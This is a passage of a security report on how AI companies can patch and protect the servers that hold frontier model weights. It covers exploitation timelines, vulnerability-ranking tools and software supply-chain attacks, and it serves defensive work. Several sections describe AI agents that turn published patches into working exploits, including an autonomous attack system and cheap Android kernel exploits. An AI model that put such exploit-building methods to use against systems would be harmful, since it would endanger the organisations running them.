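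That is still useful to operators who run Red Hat's Linux and have to wait for Red Hat's package anyway. Of the 59 flaws where evidence of exploitation came before the fix, 27 had a recorded fix within a week and 49 within 30 days. For the other ten, operators may have had no official package to install for more than a month while the flaw was publicly known to be under attack.

Small classification errors can greatly change results like these. In a first run, one data collector had labelled the publication of exploit code as an attack, which affected 40 per cent of the exploitation dates. Correcting that label cut the median gap from 39.5 days to 10.6, and later corrections and another week's data brought it to 7.6, all with the same formula. A time-to-exploit figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it measures the time until an exploit becomes public or until somebody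 uses it.

### What AI has changed

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) attributes changes in the pace of both discovery and exploitation to AI. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the monthly average of exploited flaws rose from 10.5 in 2025 to 18 in the first eight months of 2026. Zero-days rose from 8 a month to 11, with 22 in August alone. Subtracting zero-days from the totals shows that n-days rose from about 2.5 a month to 7, which accounts for most of the increase.

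Google's analysts think attackers may find it easier to have AI tools study published patches than to search for new flaws. Attackers also had more flaws to choose from, as the number disclosed each month rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) provided stronger evidence in November. The group's analysts had found an unprotected server running an AI system called exploit_agent, which turned patches for popular web applications into exploits and launched them with no person involved. According to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026), it was the first time they had seen attackers do this. Two months earlier, they had reported no fully autonomous attacks on real targets.

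The server also held data stolen from victims, so at least some of the operator's attacks had worked. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, notes that some AI-written exploits failed and that Google didn't disclose how many organisations the system had breached. The operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, which have little in common with a training cluster. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, told Matthews that attackers "are still going after known, unfixed issues", but much faster and on a larger scale.

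In late August, attackers were exploiting two zero-days in PaperCut's print-management servers. Riley reports that within a day of disclosure, security researchers had used language models to build their own working exploits. Another campaign, which also seems to have relied on language models, was under way four days after disclosure and hit hundreds of organisations.

In *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, Google announced the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google thinks it may have found the exploit in time to prevent that.

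### The price of an exploit

In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) measured the cost of turning a public Linux patch into an attack on an Android phone, whose kernel derives from Linux. They began with 10,301 Linux flaws from January 2024 to September 2026 and narrowed these to 152 that looked relevant to Android. Their AI agents reproduced 38 of them and built working exploits for 17, each of which let an ordinary app take full control of the phone's operating system. The agents used a publicly available OpenAI model and could not look up existing exploits.

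A successful exploit took a median of 14.3 hours of agent time and $321 in model fees. Including failed attempts, the cost was $1,692 per successful exploit. Shehada and Qian capped spending at $1,250 for each flaw, and most of the failed attempts reached that limit, so an attacker with a larger budget would probably have produced more than 17 exploits.

Two of the 17 flaws also threaten ordinary Linux servers: CVE-2026-53362, the container escape that OpenAI's agents used in an internal evaluation, and one of the Dirty Frag flaws. The exploits were for Android, so the costs don't apply exactly to servers. But Shehada and Qian had their agents adapt each exploit to two other kernel versions, and all 34 attempts succeeded. The median cost was about $12 for a newer version on the same branch and $33 for a neighbouring branch. Running an unusual kernel version therefore probably gives a company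 little protection.

An attacker may sometimes not need the patch to find the flaw. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account from August by Anil Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain the programming language OCaml. His own AI agents found a flaw from a rough idea of what it concerned, well before the public patch. This is a single case, and an outsider with less experience might have needed more of a hint. Still, the programmer Simon Willison took it as a sign that open-source embargoes may no longer work. During an embargo, developers prepare a fix in private and ask everyone who knows about the flaw to keep quiet.

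Copy Fail shows how much time such an attacker could gain. Its fix was in the public Linux source code for four weeks before the flaw was announced, and only the fix's significance was secret. AI agents that can recognise a security fix without being told could have started work on an exploit on the first day, while administrators who were waiting for an announcement had no reason to act until it came.

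Developers restrict some of the hacking abilities of the strongest models, which gives defenders a little time. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, reports an estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute that models anyone can download are four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capability. The gap used to be six to ten months.

### How long organisations take to patch

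Defenders move much more slowly than attackers. The credit-rating agency Moody's reported in October 2026 that organisations took a median of 87 days to fix flaws known to have been exploited and 107 days to fix the rest. Knowing about exploitation seems to have sped up fixes by only about three weeks, although the two groups may differ in other ways, such as how hard the flaws are to patch.

Bitsight collected the data in February 2026, and they cover flaws disclosed in the previous two years. The company rates other organisations' security, mostly from what it can observe over the internet. Censoring affects these data too, because a flaw disclosed in January 2026 had been public for only a few weeks and nobody could yet know how long its owner would take to patch it. If analysts leave out the flaws that are still open, they lose many of the slowest cases and the median comes out too short.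 Moody's also warned that patching times may have changed since February.

Even an accurate median doesn't show how long the slowest patches take. Half of the exploited flaws were still open after 87 days, and one unpatched server may be enough for a thief to steal model weights. An AI company with a thousand servers hosting weights could report a median patch time of two days and still have one server that nobody has updated for months.

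Subtracting Google's -7 days from Moody's 87 does not give a usual exposure window of 94 days. One figure is a mean and the other a median, they cover different sets of flaws, and Google counts from the patch's release while Moody's counts from public disclosure. Calculating an exposure window or the risk of theft requires the exploitation and patching dates for the same flaw on the same machine, which none of these surveys provides.

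Some published figures are far worse than Moody's and can be misleading. In *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9*, Sinterhauf, Aßmuth and Kaltefleiter (2026) studied about 245,000 flaws from 2009 to 2024 and reported that vendors took a median of 1,335 days to release a patch, and 1,668 days (over four and a half years) for the most severe flaws. But they used the date a flaw's database entry was last modified as a stand-in for the patch date. Database staff edit old entries for many reasons, so a flaw that the vendor fixed in a week can have a date from years later.

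In the same paper's case studies, by contrast, most of the delay came after a fix existed. The developers of OpenSSL, an encryption library, had a patch for the Heartbleed flaw within two days in 2014, but affected companies took more than six months on average to complete the repair. Microsoft released its patch for EternalBlue, a Windows flaw, in March 2017, before attackers used the flaw in the WannaCry ransomware that May. Six months after disclosure, a fifth of organisations were still vulnerable.

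### Where a fix gets held up

Shehada and Qian traced this delay in more detail for the 17 flaws their agents had exploited, because changes to Linux and Android's kernel are recorded publicly. A fix passes from the main Linux source into Google's common Android kernel, then into a dated branch (a version that Google maintains for particular devices), and then into the firmware that a phone's owner installs.

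Fixes took a median of 21.5 days to reach the dated branches, across 201 combinations of flaw and branch. They took a median of 181 days from the original repair to reach the firmware of Google's Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones. Most of the delay therefore came after Google had a repaired kernel.

Both medians count only flaws that were patched. Another 196 combinations of flaw and branch were still unpatched when support ended or the study stopped. When Shehada and Qian included them, counting each for as long as they could observe it, the median rose from 21.5 days to at least 71.4. The phone median of 181 days is based on only eight combinations of flaw and phone. Nine more were still unpatched, with a median wait of 154 days so far.

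The phones received regular updates throughout this period, but a dated branch receives only selected fixes, so a phone can get a new kernel every month and still miss a repair that exists elsewhere. For one flaw, a repaired branch was available on 1 July 2026, but the Pixel 10 remained vulnerable until at least 15 September, through three firmware releases and two kernel updates. Four of the eight repairs arrived only when Google moved the phone to another branch.

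The delays may be partly because nobody flagged these fixes as urgent. Android's security bulletins, which tell phone makers what to repair, had listed only three of the 17 flaws. Once a repaired kernel was available for the phone, fixes for widely publicized flaws took a median of 96 days to reach its firmware, compared with 161 days for the others, though these medians come from only three and five cases, respectively.

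Server software also passes through several suppliers before it reaches an operator, so an update may not contain the fix that matters. An operator who installs every update therefore still has to check for each fix by name.

### What carries over to an AI company's cluster

None of these measurements comes from a cluster that holds frontier weights. Technology companies made up 17 per cent of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, more than any other industry, but Kutscher doesn't separate AI developers from other technology companies.

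The figures on attackers' speed probably apply to AI companies better than the figures on defenders' delays. A kernel exploit works on any machine with the same kernel and similar settings, so if attackers can build one in a day, an AI company has no more time to patch than a university does. Weight hosts differ in how easily attackers can reach them. The zero-days that Mandiant encountered most often were in internet-facing servers, and in Google's figures for 2026, firewalls and similar network-edge equipment account for 14 per cent of exploited flaws. These statistics therefore mostly concern the first step of an attack, getting into the company, whereas weight hosts are usually further inside.

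There is much less evidence about the software on those hosts. Mascellino reports that Google counted more than 1,500 AI-related flaws disclosed in 2026, including 212 in software that runs and serves models, but could confirm attacks on only a handful of the 1,500. Google also said it had not yet seen a zero-day attack on AI infrastructure. That is hard to reconcile with the first ShadowRay campaign, which began two months before Anyscale disclosed the flaw in Ray, according to MITRE's dates. Google may not have counted the flaw because Anyscale disputes it.

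The low number may mean that few attackers have tried, or that few people would notice if they did. Most of the first-hand observations in Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's data come from honeypots, decoy machines that record attacks, which don't record what happens inside a private network. A spy's one-time use of a zero-day against a single AI company may never appear in a catalogue. In Mandiant's espionage cases, intruders went undetected for a median of 122 days. Intruders using the BRICKSTORM malware stayed for nearly 400 days, while companies typically keep their logs for 90. Exploitation dates are therefore probably least reliable for the attackers who most want frontier weights.

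Moody's 87-day median is a poor guide to how quickly an AI company patches, because it covers organisations of every kind, many of them with old equipment and small security teams. An AI company could be much faster because it has skilled engineers and large groups of nearly identical machines. But it could be slower on some layers, because accelerator drivers are hard to change and it doesn't want to interrupt training jobs.

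Part of the delay affects every operator, because nobody can install a fix that doesn't exist. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy could determine whether disclosure or the first recorded patch came first for 525 exploited flaws. For 365 of them, the patch came after disclosure, by a median of 13 days. Some of those patches may have existed earlier without a dated record. But an AI company that gets its software from the same distributors would often have had to wait just as long, however quick its engineers were.

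The company can measure the rest of the delay more accurately than any outsider could. It needs the date each fix became available and the date each machine received it. It also has to count the machines still waiting for a fix, because leaving them out would make the delay look shorter than it is, as happened in the Android figures. To count them, it first has to know which of its machines have the flaw.

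## Finding exposed systems and ranking what to fix first

When a flaw like Copy Fail becomes public, an AI company has to work out which of its machines have the flaw and which of those could lead an attacker to the weights. Both answers depend on an inventory, an up-to-date record of the company's machines and the software on each. CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment* notes that vendors can usually say which patch fixes which flaw in which version, but operators have to keep their own record of which versions they run and where.

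### Which machines can reach the weights

A company can build this inventory by starting from the weight files and working outwards. It lists the storage that holds each checkpoint, the machines and accounts that can read that storage, and the machines that can log in to any of those with administrator rights. The last group is easy to overlook and includes the job scheduler, the backup server, the system that builds and deploys containers, and any laptop from which an engineer can administer a training server. The company's own vulnerability scanner is also a weight host if it logs in to every server as root, because it can then read whatever is on those servers.

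In a list of security controls for AI systems, RAND recommends a central inventory of models in production, regular scans of the systems that manage weights, and keeping weights on secure servers and off local devices. But many copies of a frontier model are not in production. A researcher may copy a checkpoint to another cluster for an experiment, or a team may convert the weights to a more compact number format. A fine-tuned version contains nearly everything the original does. RAND also recommends regular backups, each of which is another copy. When an inference server crashes, the operating system may save the server's memory to disk for debugging, and that file can contain weights.

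If a copy of the weights sits on a forgotten storage server, the company can patch every weight host on its list within a day and still have the model stolen. Security teams can search for stray copies by looking for very large files and for large reads in the storage logs. Comparing checksums (short fingerprints computed from a file's contents) finds exact duplicates but misses copies that have been converted to another format. Letting fewer machines read the checkpoints probably helps more, since it leaves fewer places to search.

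The inventory also has to name whoever installs the patches on each layer. When a company rents its machines, that depends on what it rents. Contracts differ, but the usual division is this:

| What the company rents | The provider patches | The company patches |
|---|---|---|
| A whole physical server | The management controller and most other firmware | The operating system, accelerator driver and everything above them |
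| A virtual machine | All firmware, the host's operating system and the hypervisor | The virtual machine's own kernel, the driver and everything above them |
| A managed container cluster | All of the above layers up to the hypervisor, and the cluster's control software | The containers, and often the timing of updates to the servers' operating system |

For a hypervisor flaw such as Januscape, a customer can only ask whether the provider has finished patching and, if it hasn't, decide whether to move the weights elsewhere.

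### What runs on each machine

A container for an inference server can hold hundreds of software packages, many of which nobody at the company chose directly. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of these components and their versions. If the company has an SBOM for every container image and a record of which images run where, it can find every server with a faulty video decoder with one database query. An SBOM won't reveal copied code, such as the lines that caused the pickle flaws in inference servers.

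A component can also be present but harmless, perhaps because the program never calls the faulty function. Suppliers can publish a VEX statement to tell customers whether a known flaw affects a product. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, traces VEX to the same NTIA-led process that produced much of the guidance on SBOMs. These statements save a lot of work, but an operator of weight hosts has reason to be careful with them, because the takeovers of Triton and vLLM both began with an information leak that looked minor on its own.

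Scanners check what is on the machines. Some probe a machine over the network and detect only the services that respond. Others log in, or run a small program on the machine, and read the version of every package, which is the practical way to find an outdated kernel. Both kinds then compare what they find against a database of known flaws.

Many scanners rely on the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) for this, and it became less complete in 2026. NIST, the standards agency that runs the database, used to try to "enrich" every entry with a severity score and a list of affected products. On 15 April, NIST (2026) announced that it would now enrich only flaws that meet certain criteria. Submissions had grown by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025, and NIST couldn't keep up even though it enriched a record of nearly 42,000 entries in 2025. Tenable's *As the NVD scales back CVE enrichment*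 lists the flaws that still get priority: those in the KEV catalogue, those in software that the federal government uses, and those in software that a 2021 executive order classes as critical. NIST marked its unfinished entries from before March 2026 "Not Scheduled", though anyone can email NIST to ask it to enrich a particular entry.

A scanner that depends on NVD can't match a flaw to a machine if the entry lacks the list of affected products, so it may report a machine as clean only because nobody completed the entry. Linux kernel flaws probably still qualify for enrichment, but flaws in a young open-source inference server may not. Tenable has an interest in stressing the problem because it sells a scanner that competes on data quality, but NIST itself concedes that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws.

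Even a complete entry can come too late. Tenable's *Cyber risk lurks in the vulnerability disclosure gaps* found that flaws from January 2024 to September 2025 took an average of 15 days to appear in NVD. Only 2.6 per cent had public exploit code, but more than half of those had it within a week. Other flaws have no record in the official CVE list, on which NVD is based. Empirical Security, which builds models to forecast exploitation, counted at least 1,983 such flaws on 5 October 2026, all with a public advisory and a CVE number. A company can cover much of this gap by reading the security advisories of the projects its weight hosts depend on.

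### Four ranking tools

A good inventory and scanner produce a very long list of flaws. Microsoft fixed 1,093 on 10 November 2026 and more than 5,100 in the year up to then, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). A year earlier it was fixing about 100 a month. Yet attackers are not known to be using more of them. KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026) counted 21 Microsoft flaws marked as exploited by the end of November, compared with 23 in 2025, although reports of attacks on the newest flaws may still come in.

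The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is now at version 4.0. Its base score, which runs from 0 to 10, rates a flaw's severity by how an attacker reaches it, how hard the attack is, whether the attack requires an account, and how much it damages secrecy, accuracy and availability. The vendor or a researcher supplies these values. Users can add values for the current threat and for their own environment. Rapid7 (2023) stresses that nobody should judge risk by the base score alone, but many organisations do, because adding the other values takes staff and a good inventory.

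The formula also limits how much those extra values can help with weights. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the specification from the non-profit that maintains CVSS, the base score already assumes the worst for the threat and the environment, so marking secrecy as vital on weight hosts doesn't raise their scores. A company can only separate those hosts from the rest by lowering the scores of everything else. NIST's cut also affects CVSS, because NIST no longer routinely adds its own score when the organisation that submitted the flaw has provided one. That organisation is often the vendor, and fewer people now check its scores.

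The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. Its builders train a statistical model on past attacks, using information including the type of programming error and whether exploit code is public. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announced version 5 for release on 15 June 2026, with scores for more than 318,000 flaws. By the builders' own figures, version 5 scored 0.633 and its predecessor 0.514, on a scale where random guessing gets about 0.025 and perfect ranking gets 1. Thinner NVD entries may give the model less information, but it still scores every published flaw.

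The KEV catalogue has the simplest output, since a flaw is either on the list or not. It had 1,484 entries at the end of 2025, according to Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse*, and 0dayNews' *CISA KEV remediation deadlines* showed 1,814 in early December 2026. The later figure is about one in 175 of the flaws that EPSS covers. NIST's change hardly affects KEV, because NIST gives priority to flaws in the catalogue.

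KEV and CVSS often lead to different priorities. The only flaw in Microsoft's November release with known attacks was in Outlook and could expose a user's login details. Greig (2026) reported its severity score as 6.5 in *Microsoft’s Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row*. Microsoft rated 63 other flaws critical, so a team patching in order of severity would have reached the Outlook flaw late.

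### Walking through the decision tree

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a decision. CERT/CC's example tree for operators, version 1.0.0, has four questions:

1. Is anyone exploiting the flaw? The answer is "none", "public PoC" (exploit code or a well-known method is public) or "active".
2. How exposed is the system? "Small" means a local program or a tightly controlled network, "controlled" means some restrictions are in place, and "open" means the internet or something like it.
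3. Can attackers reliably automate the attack, from finding targets to running the exploit?
4. How bad would the effect be on people's safety and the organisation's mission, from "low" to "very high"?

The answers lead to one of four outcomes. "Defer" means doing nothing for now, "scheduled" means waiting for regular maintenance, "out-of-cycle" means acting at the next opportunity, with overtime if necessary, and "immediate" means acting now, even if normal operations have to stop.

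Suppose a flaw has public exploit code, the affected system has controlled exposure, and the impact would be very high. The patch is scheduled if attackers can't automate the attack and out-of-cycle if they can. If they can't automate it but real attacks begin, the patch is also out-of-cycle, or immediate if the system is open to the internet.

Of the 72 possible combinations, 42 lead to scheduled, 20 to out-of-cycle, 7 to defer and 3 to immediate. All three immediate combinations require both active exploitation and open exposure, so a weight host deep inside a company's network can never reach the top priority. The fourth question also fits weights awkwardly, because a theft leaves the company's service running and injures nobody directly, so a literal reader might call the impact low. The company has to decide in advance that losing the weights counts as a failure of its mission or a catastrophe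 for safety.

CISA adopted a shorter tree in June 2026, in a directive that sets deadlines for US federal agencies. Its questions are whether the flaw is in KEV, whether the machine is publicly exposed, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether success gives them partial or total control. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) states that, for every CVE, the agency publishes the answers to all of these questions except the one about exposure. But Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, says that only 45.8 per cent of CVEs had this data. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells the missing data.

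### Three invented flaws

Suppose an AI company learns of three flaws on the same morning. Criminals are already exploiting the first, which lets any customer who signs up take over an internet-facing inference server with weights in memory. The second is a kernel flaw on an internal server that hosts weights. It gives an ordinary user root access, and exploit code is public, but nobody has reported an attack. The third lets anyone who can connect to an office archive server take full control of it without logging in. That server is on an isolated network with no route to the weights, and no exploit is public.

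The scores and probabilities below are also invented. The last two rows follow from the published trees, assuming the company rates the impact as very high for the first two flaws and low for the third.

| Tool | Public inference server | Kernel on weight host | Isolated office server |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS base score | 8.7 | 8.5 | 9.3 |
| EPSS | 92% | 6% | 1% |
| KEV | Listed | Not listed | Not listed |
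| CERT/CC's tree | Immediate | Scheduled | Defer |
| CISA's tree | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | Next major system upgrade | 60 days |

A company that mainly wants to protect its weights should fix the inference server first, then the kernel, then the office server. CVSS puts the office server first because the base score doesn't account for isolation. A common policy of fixing everything scored 7 or above would give all three the same priority.

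EPSS ranks the three flaws in the right order, but partly by luck, because it would give the kernel flaw the same 6 per cent on a weight host as on a student's laptop. A company that acts only on scores above 10 per cent would leave that flaw unfixed. KEV identifies the inference server flaw but can't distinguish between the other two.

CISA's tree ranks the office server above the weight host. Attackers could automate attacks on the office flaw, whereas they would have to get onto the machine before using the kernel flaw, and the tree doesn't consider what the machine holds. If CISA later added the kernel flaw to KEV, the deadline would become 14 days, but only after somebody had noticed an attack. This design is reasonable for its purpose. Chris Butera, a CISA official, told Cybersecurity Dive that the concern was systems that attackers can exploit "en masse". Model theft is different because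 attackers may need to succeed only once, on one machine.

CERT/CC's tree gives the right order, but "scheduled" is too slow for the kernel flaw if the next maintenance is two months away. CERT/CC offers the tree as an example, so an AI company could change it to make any flaw that gives root on a weight host out-of-cycle once exploit code is public. It might even drop the condition about public code, because Shehada and Qian's agents built kernel exploits so cheaply that the lack of a public one is weak evidence that a well-funded attacker has none.

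The decision trees also help when a patch isn't ready. If the company restricts the inference server to a few known customers, its exposure may drop from open to controlled, and the outcome may drop from immediate to out-of-cycle. CERT/CC warns that this kind of restriction works only until someone changes the firewall rule.

### Attackers who avoid notice

The main objection to EPSS and KEV is that both depend on attacks that somebody noticed. EPSS, for example, gets attack data from partners such as F5 Labs, a security research group. A spy's single attack on one AI company may go unnoticed, and the flaw it exploited can then keep a low EPSS score and stay out of KEV.

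Tests of EPSS can't reveal this weakness, because they count a low probability as correct when nobody observes an attack. An unnoticed theft therefore makes EPSS look more accurate. CERT/CC has also criticised EPSS because outsiders can't inspect how it works, and because the people who donate the data and labour could stop at any time. FIRST, which publishes the scores, says EPSS measures only threat and tells users to assess the rest of the risk separately.

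The usual reply is that no team can fix everything, so it has to choose. There is little evidence on how much teams can fix. Splunk's *What is EPSS?* cites research that businesses and technology vendors fix only 5 to 20 per cent of vulnerabilities, but doesn't describe the research. Empirical Security calculates that fixing everything with a CVSS score of 7 or above would mean fixing more than half of all published flaws. No company runs all published software, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that this rule would require most organisations to fix several times as many flaws as they do now. The workload is also growing. Rapid7 counted 8,539 high and critical flaws in the second quarter of 2026, twice as many as a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *8,539 reasons to rethink how vulnerabilities get patched*.

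This reply is convincing for a company's thousands of laptops, office systems and public websites. Most attackers there use known exploits, and fixing the flaws they target first also blocks a common way into the company. It is less convincing for weight hosts. CERT/CC treats a patch or a bundle of patches as the unit of work, and one kernel update can fix hundreds of flaws at once. If a thousand servers run the same software, the security team has one update to approve, however many CVEs it covers. The limit is how often the company can test the update and restart the servers.

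An AI company could therefore install every security fix on its weight hosts and use the ranking tools there only to decide which fixes can't wait for the next planned restart. It would install a fix early if the vulnerability was listed in KEV or its EPSS score rose suddenly, but it would not skip a fix because of a low score.

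## Obtaining a patch and checking that it is genuine

A patch usually passes through several other organisations between the developer who writes it and the machine that needs it. Each can add days of delay and gives an attacker a chance to tamper with the software. Updates often run with high privileges, so a malicious one can give an attacker control of a weight host even if the host has no flaw to exploit.

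### From private report to internal mirror

Whoever finds a flaw normally reports it privately to the software's developers, who prepare a fix under an embargo. Open-source projects often notify the main Linux distributors early so that the distributors can build their packages in advance, and commercial vendors sometimes warn their largest customers. The developers then publish the fix and an advisory, and the distributors release their packages. A large operator usually copies the packages to an internal mirror, its own server from which its machines install software.

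Copy Fail's dates show where the time can go:

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| Private report to a fix in the main Linux source | 9 |
| Fix in the public source to public disclosure | 28 |
| Disclosure to Ubuntu's repaired kernels | 4 to 20 |

Writing the fix took much less time than getting it to users. The stage in between is the most awkward because Linux developers work in public, so attackers can read a fix and learn where the flaw is before Ubuntu's users can easily install it.

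Early notice shortens the last stage, but every extra recipient might leak it. Leaks matter more now that AI agents can work from a rumour alone, as those of Madhavapeddy, the OCaml maintainer, did. A reader's comment on Schneier's post lists some of Madhavapeddy's proposals: developing fixes in private, releasing new versions continuously, and blocking attacks at the networks that deliver web traffic until a patch is ready. Blocking attacks at those networks would protect a public website but do little against a kernel flaw on an internal server.

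A cloud provider that knows about a hypervisor flaw before disclosure can patch its hosts early, which may protect an AI company that rents virtual machines from it even if the company itself gets no notice. A company that runs its own servers gets the fix when attackers do, unless it has arranged earlier access.

The internal mirror adds its own delay if it updates once a day or if somebody has to approve each package, but it lets the company check packages in one place, and the weight hosts don't need internet access. A mirror is also a good target for attackers. SLSA, a specification for protecting software on its way from developer to user, cites a researcher who ran mirrors of several popular package registries and could have used them to distribute malicious software.

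### When the update is the attack

A well-known malicious update is the 2024 backdoor in xz, a compression library that most Linux systems include. An attacker using the name Jia Tan did useful work for the project for more than two years and became one of its maintainers. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor, which on some distributions would have let the attacker run commands through the remote login service. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it about five weeks later while investigating why logins had become slightly slower. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, so operators who installed new versions quickly were in more danger than those who waited.

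More recent attackers have mostly hijacked projects that were already popular. On 11 May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of TanStack's web application libraries on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that they published 84 versions in six minutes. The malware stole credentials and spread to more than 170 packages, including some under Mistral AI's name, according to SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026).

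The attack also reached two employees' devices at OpenAI. OpenAI reports in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that the attackers accessed some of the internal code repositories those employees could use and took a limited number of credentials. It found no evidence that they had reached its production systems or intellectual property, or that anyone had misused the credentials. Still, the attackers ran code inside a frontier AI company and captured credentials there, which is how the LastPass intruders began.

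After a similar attack on the npm package axios in March, OpenAI had started to introduce a setting that blocks very new packages, but the two devices hadn't received it yet. A defence against malicious updates can therefore take time to roll out, just as a patch does.

Attackers can also get in through security tools. In the spring of 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python library that lets programs use many different language models. The *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, traces the attack to a compromise involving Trivy, a vulnerability scanner, which exposed a credential for publishing packages. The malicious versions were available for about two and a half hours, and users downloaded them more than 119,000 times. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was newest. A lock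 file prevents such automatic changes of version by listing the exact version and checksum of every package, but somebody still has to decide when to update it.

### What signatures and build records prove

Software publishers usually sign their updates. They use a private key to compute a signature from the file, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the file hasn't changed since. Open Security Architecture's *CM-14 Signed Components* reproduces a NIST control that bars installing chosen components, such as patches, drivers and firmware, unless they have a signature the organisation recognises.

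A valid signature shows that someone with the key approved the file, but that person may be dishonest or may not be the key's rightful owner. The code repositories that the attackers accessed at OpenAI contained certificates for signing its apps, and OpenAI replaced them in case somebody used them to pass off malware as its software. Signatures on old versions stay valid, so an attacker may be able to give a machine a genuine but outdated package with a known flaw. The update program therefore also has to refuse versions older than the one installed.

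Most operators install compiled programs, and an attacker who controls the build server can add malicious code while the source remains clean. Reproducible builds make this detectable because everyone who compiles the same source in the same way gets an identical file, so an independent group can rebuild the program and compare the results. This comparison would miss a backdoor in the source, which would appear in both copies. In the xz case, part of the code that installed the backdoor was in the release archive but missing from the project's public repository. Rebuilding from the archive would have reproduced the backdoor, but comparing the archive with the repository could have revealed the extra code.

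SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) centers on provenance, a record of where and how a package was built. Build Level 1 requires that this record exist. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to generate and sign it. Level 3 also requires the service to prevent builds from influencing one another or accessing its signing keys.

The malicious TanStack packages had valid provenance that named the correct repository and build process. The attackers had proposed a code change that ran with the project's own permissions and left malicious files in a cache. The project's release process later loaded those files, and the malicious code took a temporary credential from memory and used it to publish and sign the packages. Several reports described the packages as SLSA Level 3, but according to SLSA, npm's provenance reaches only Level 2, and Level 3 isolation would have prevented the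 attackers from poisoning the cache. Both build runs that published malicious packages had ended in failure. An alert for packages published by failed runs could have caught the attack within minutes, but standard SLSA tools don't check for that.

| Check | What it shows | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Someone with the key approved this exact file | A file signed by a thief or a dishonest maintainer, or an old version with known flaws |
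| Reproducible build | The program matches the source | A backdoor in the source |
| SLSA Build Level 1 | How the package was built, by its producer's account | A false record |
| SLSA Build Level 2 | Which service built it, and from which repository | Tampering inside the build, as with TanStack |
| SLSA Build Level 3 | Also that other builds could not interfere | Malicious source code or a malicious dependency |

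SLSA rates each package separately from its dependencies, so a Level 3 inference server can include a library with no provenance. It also doesn't cover code quality. A package can pass every check in the table and still have the flaw the operator wanted to remove.

### The dispute over cooldowns

None of these checks reliably catches a malicious version published through a project's real release process, but other people often notice one soon after it appears. A cooldown gives them time to do so by making software tools ignore a new package version until it has been public for some days.

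Few projects chose to use a cooldown at first. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates. Only 135 had adopted a cooldown by the end of April 2026, ten months after GitHub made the feature generally available, and most of these used seven days. In July, GitHub made a three-day cooldown the default (*Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, GitHub, 2026).

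GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 widely reported attacks between 2018 and 2026, and concludes that a cooldown could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious versions. Brockmeier (2026), in *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*, describes an earlier review of ten attacks by William Woodruff, who estimated that a seven-day wait would reduce exposure by 80 to 90 per cent. Both reviews cover only discovered attacks, so they may overstate how often waiting works. The xz backdoor went unnoticed for about five weeks, and an attacker who knows that the target waits seven days can program the malware to stay inactive for longer.

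In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* (2026), Cal Paterson objects that somebody has to install a new version first, and argues that registries should use upload queues instead. A new version would be public for inspection for some days before the registry distributed it to ordinary users. Debian already makes packages wait two to ten days before they enter its "testing" distribution. A queue would also give a project's real maintainers time to notice a release they hadn't made.

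Woodruff replied that security companies, which have a financial interest in finding malware quickly, do much of the detection, so a cooldown doesn't depend on other users being hacked. The LiteLLM attack only partly supports this reply. PyPI received 13 reports from concerned users, the first 79 minutes after the upload. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*, people noticed the malware because a bug in it crashed their machines. If everyone had waited three days and the malware had worked properly, it might have taken longer to find. Woodruff agreed that upload queues would be better but thought it would be hard to take instant publication away from developers who are used to it. Brockmeier notes that registries such as PyPI had announced no plans for queues by April 2026.

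The other main objection is that a cooldown delays good releases too. *Dependency cooldowns considered harmful* argues that a flat delay protects against the less frequent danger and delays fixes for known flaws, which are needed far more often. Three days is a long time when researchers can build an exploit within a day of disclosure, as they did for PaperCut. One of Brockmeier's readers thought most sites could accept a week's delay, because attackers can't probe everyone at once, but added that attackers are likely to probe a high-value target on the first day. A frontier AI company is such a target, at least for its internet-facing servers.

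For systems that host model weights, how long to wait before installing a release depends on what is in it. New features are seldom urgent, so waiting a week for them does little harm and avoids many bad releases, but a security fix may be needed the same day.

### The exception for security fixes

Dependabot and Renovate, a similar tool, both skip the cooldown for security updates by default. Dependabot checks a project's dependency versions against GitHub's database of security advisories. If an advisory lists one of those versions as vulnerable, Dependabot proposes the fixed version immediately.

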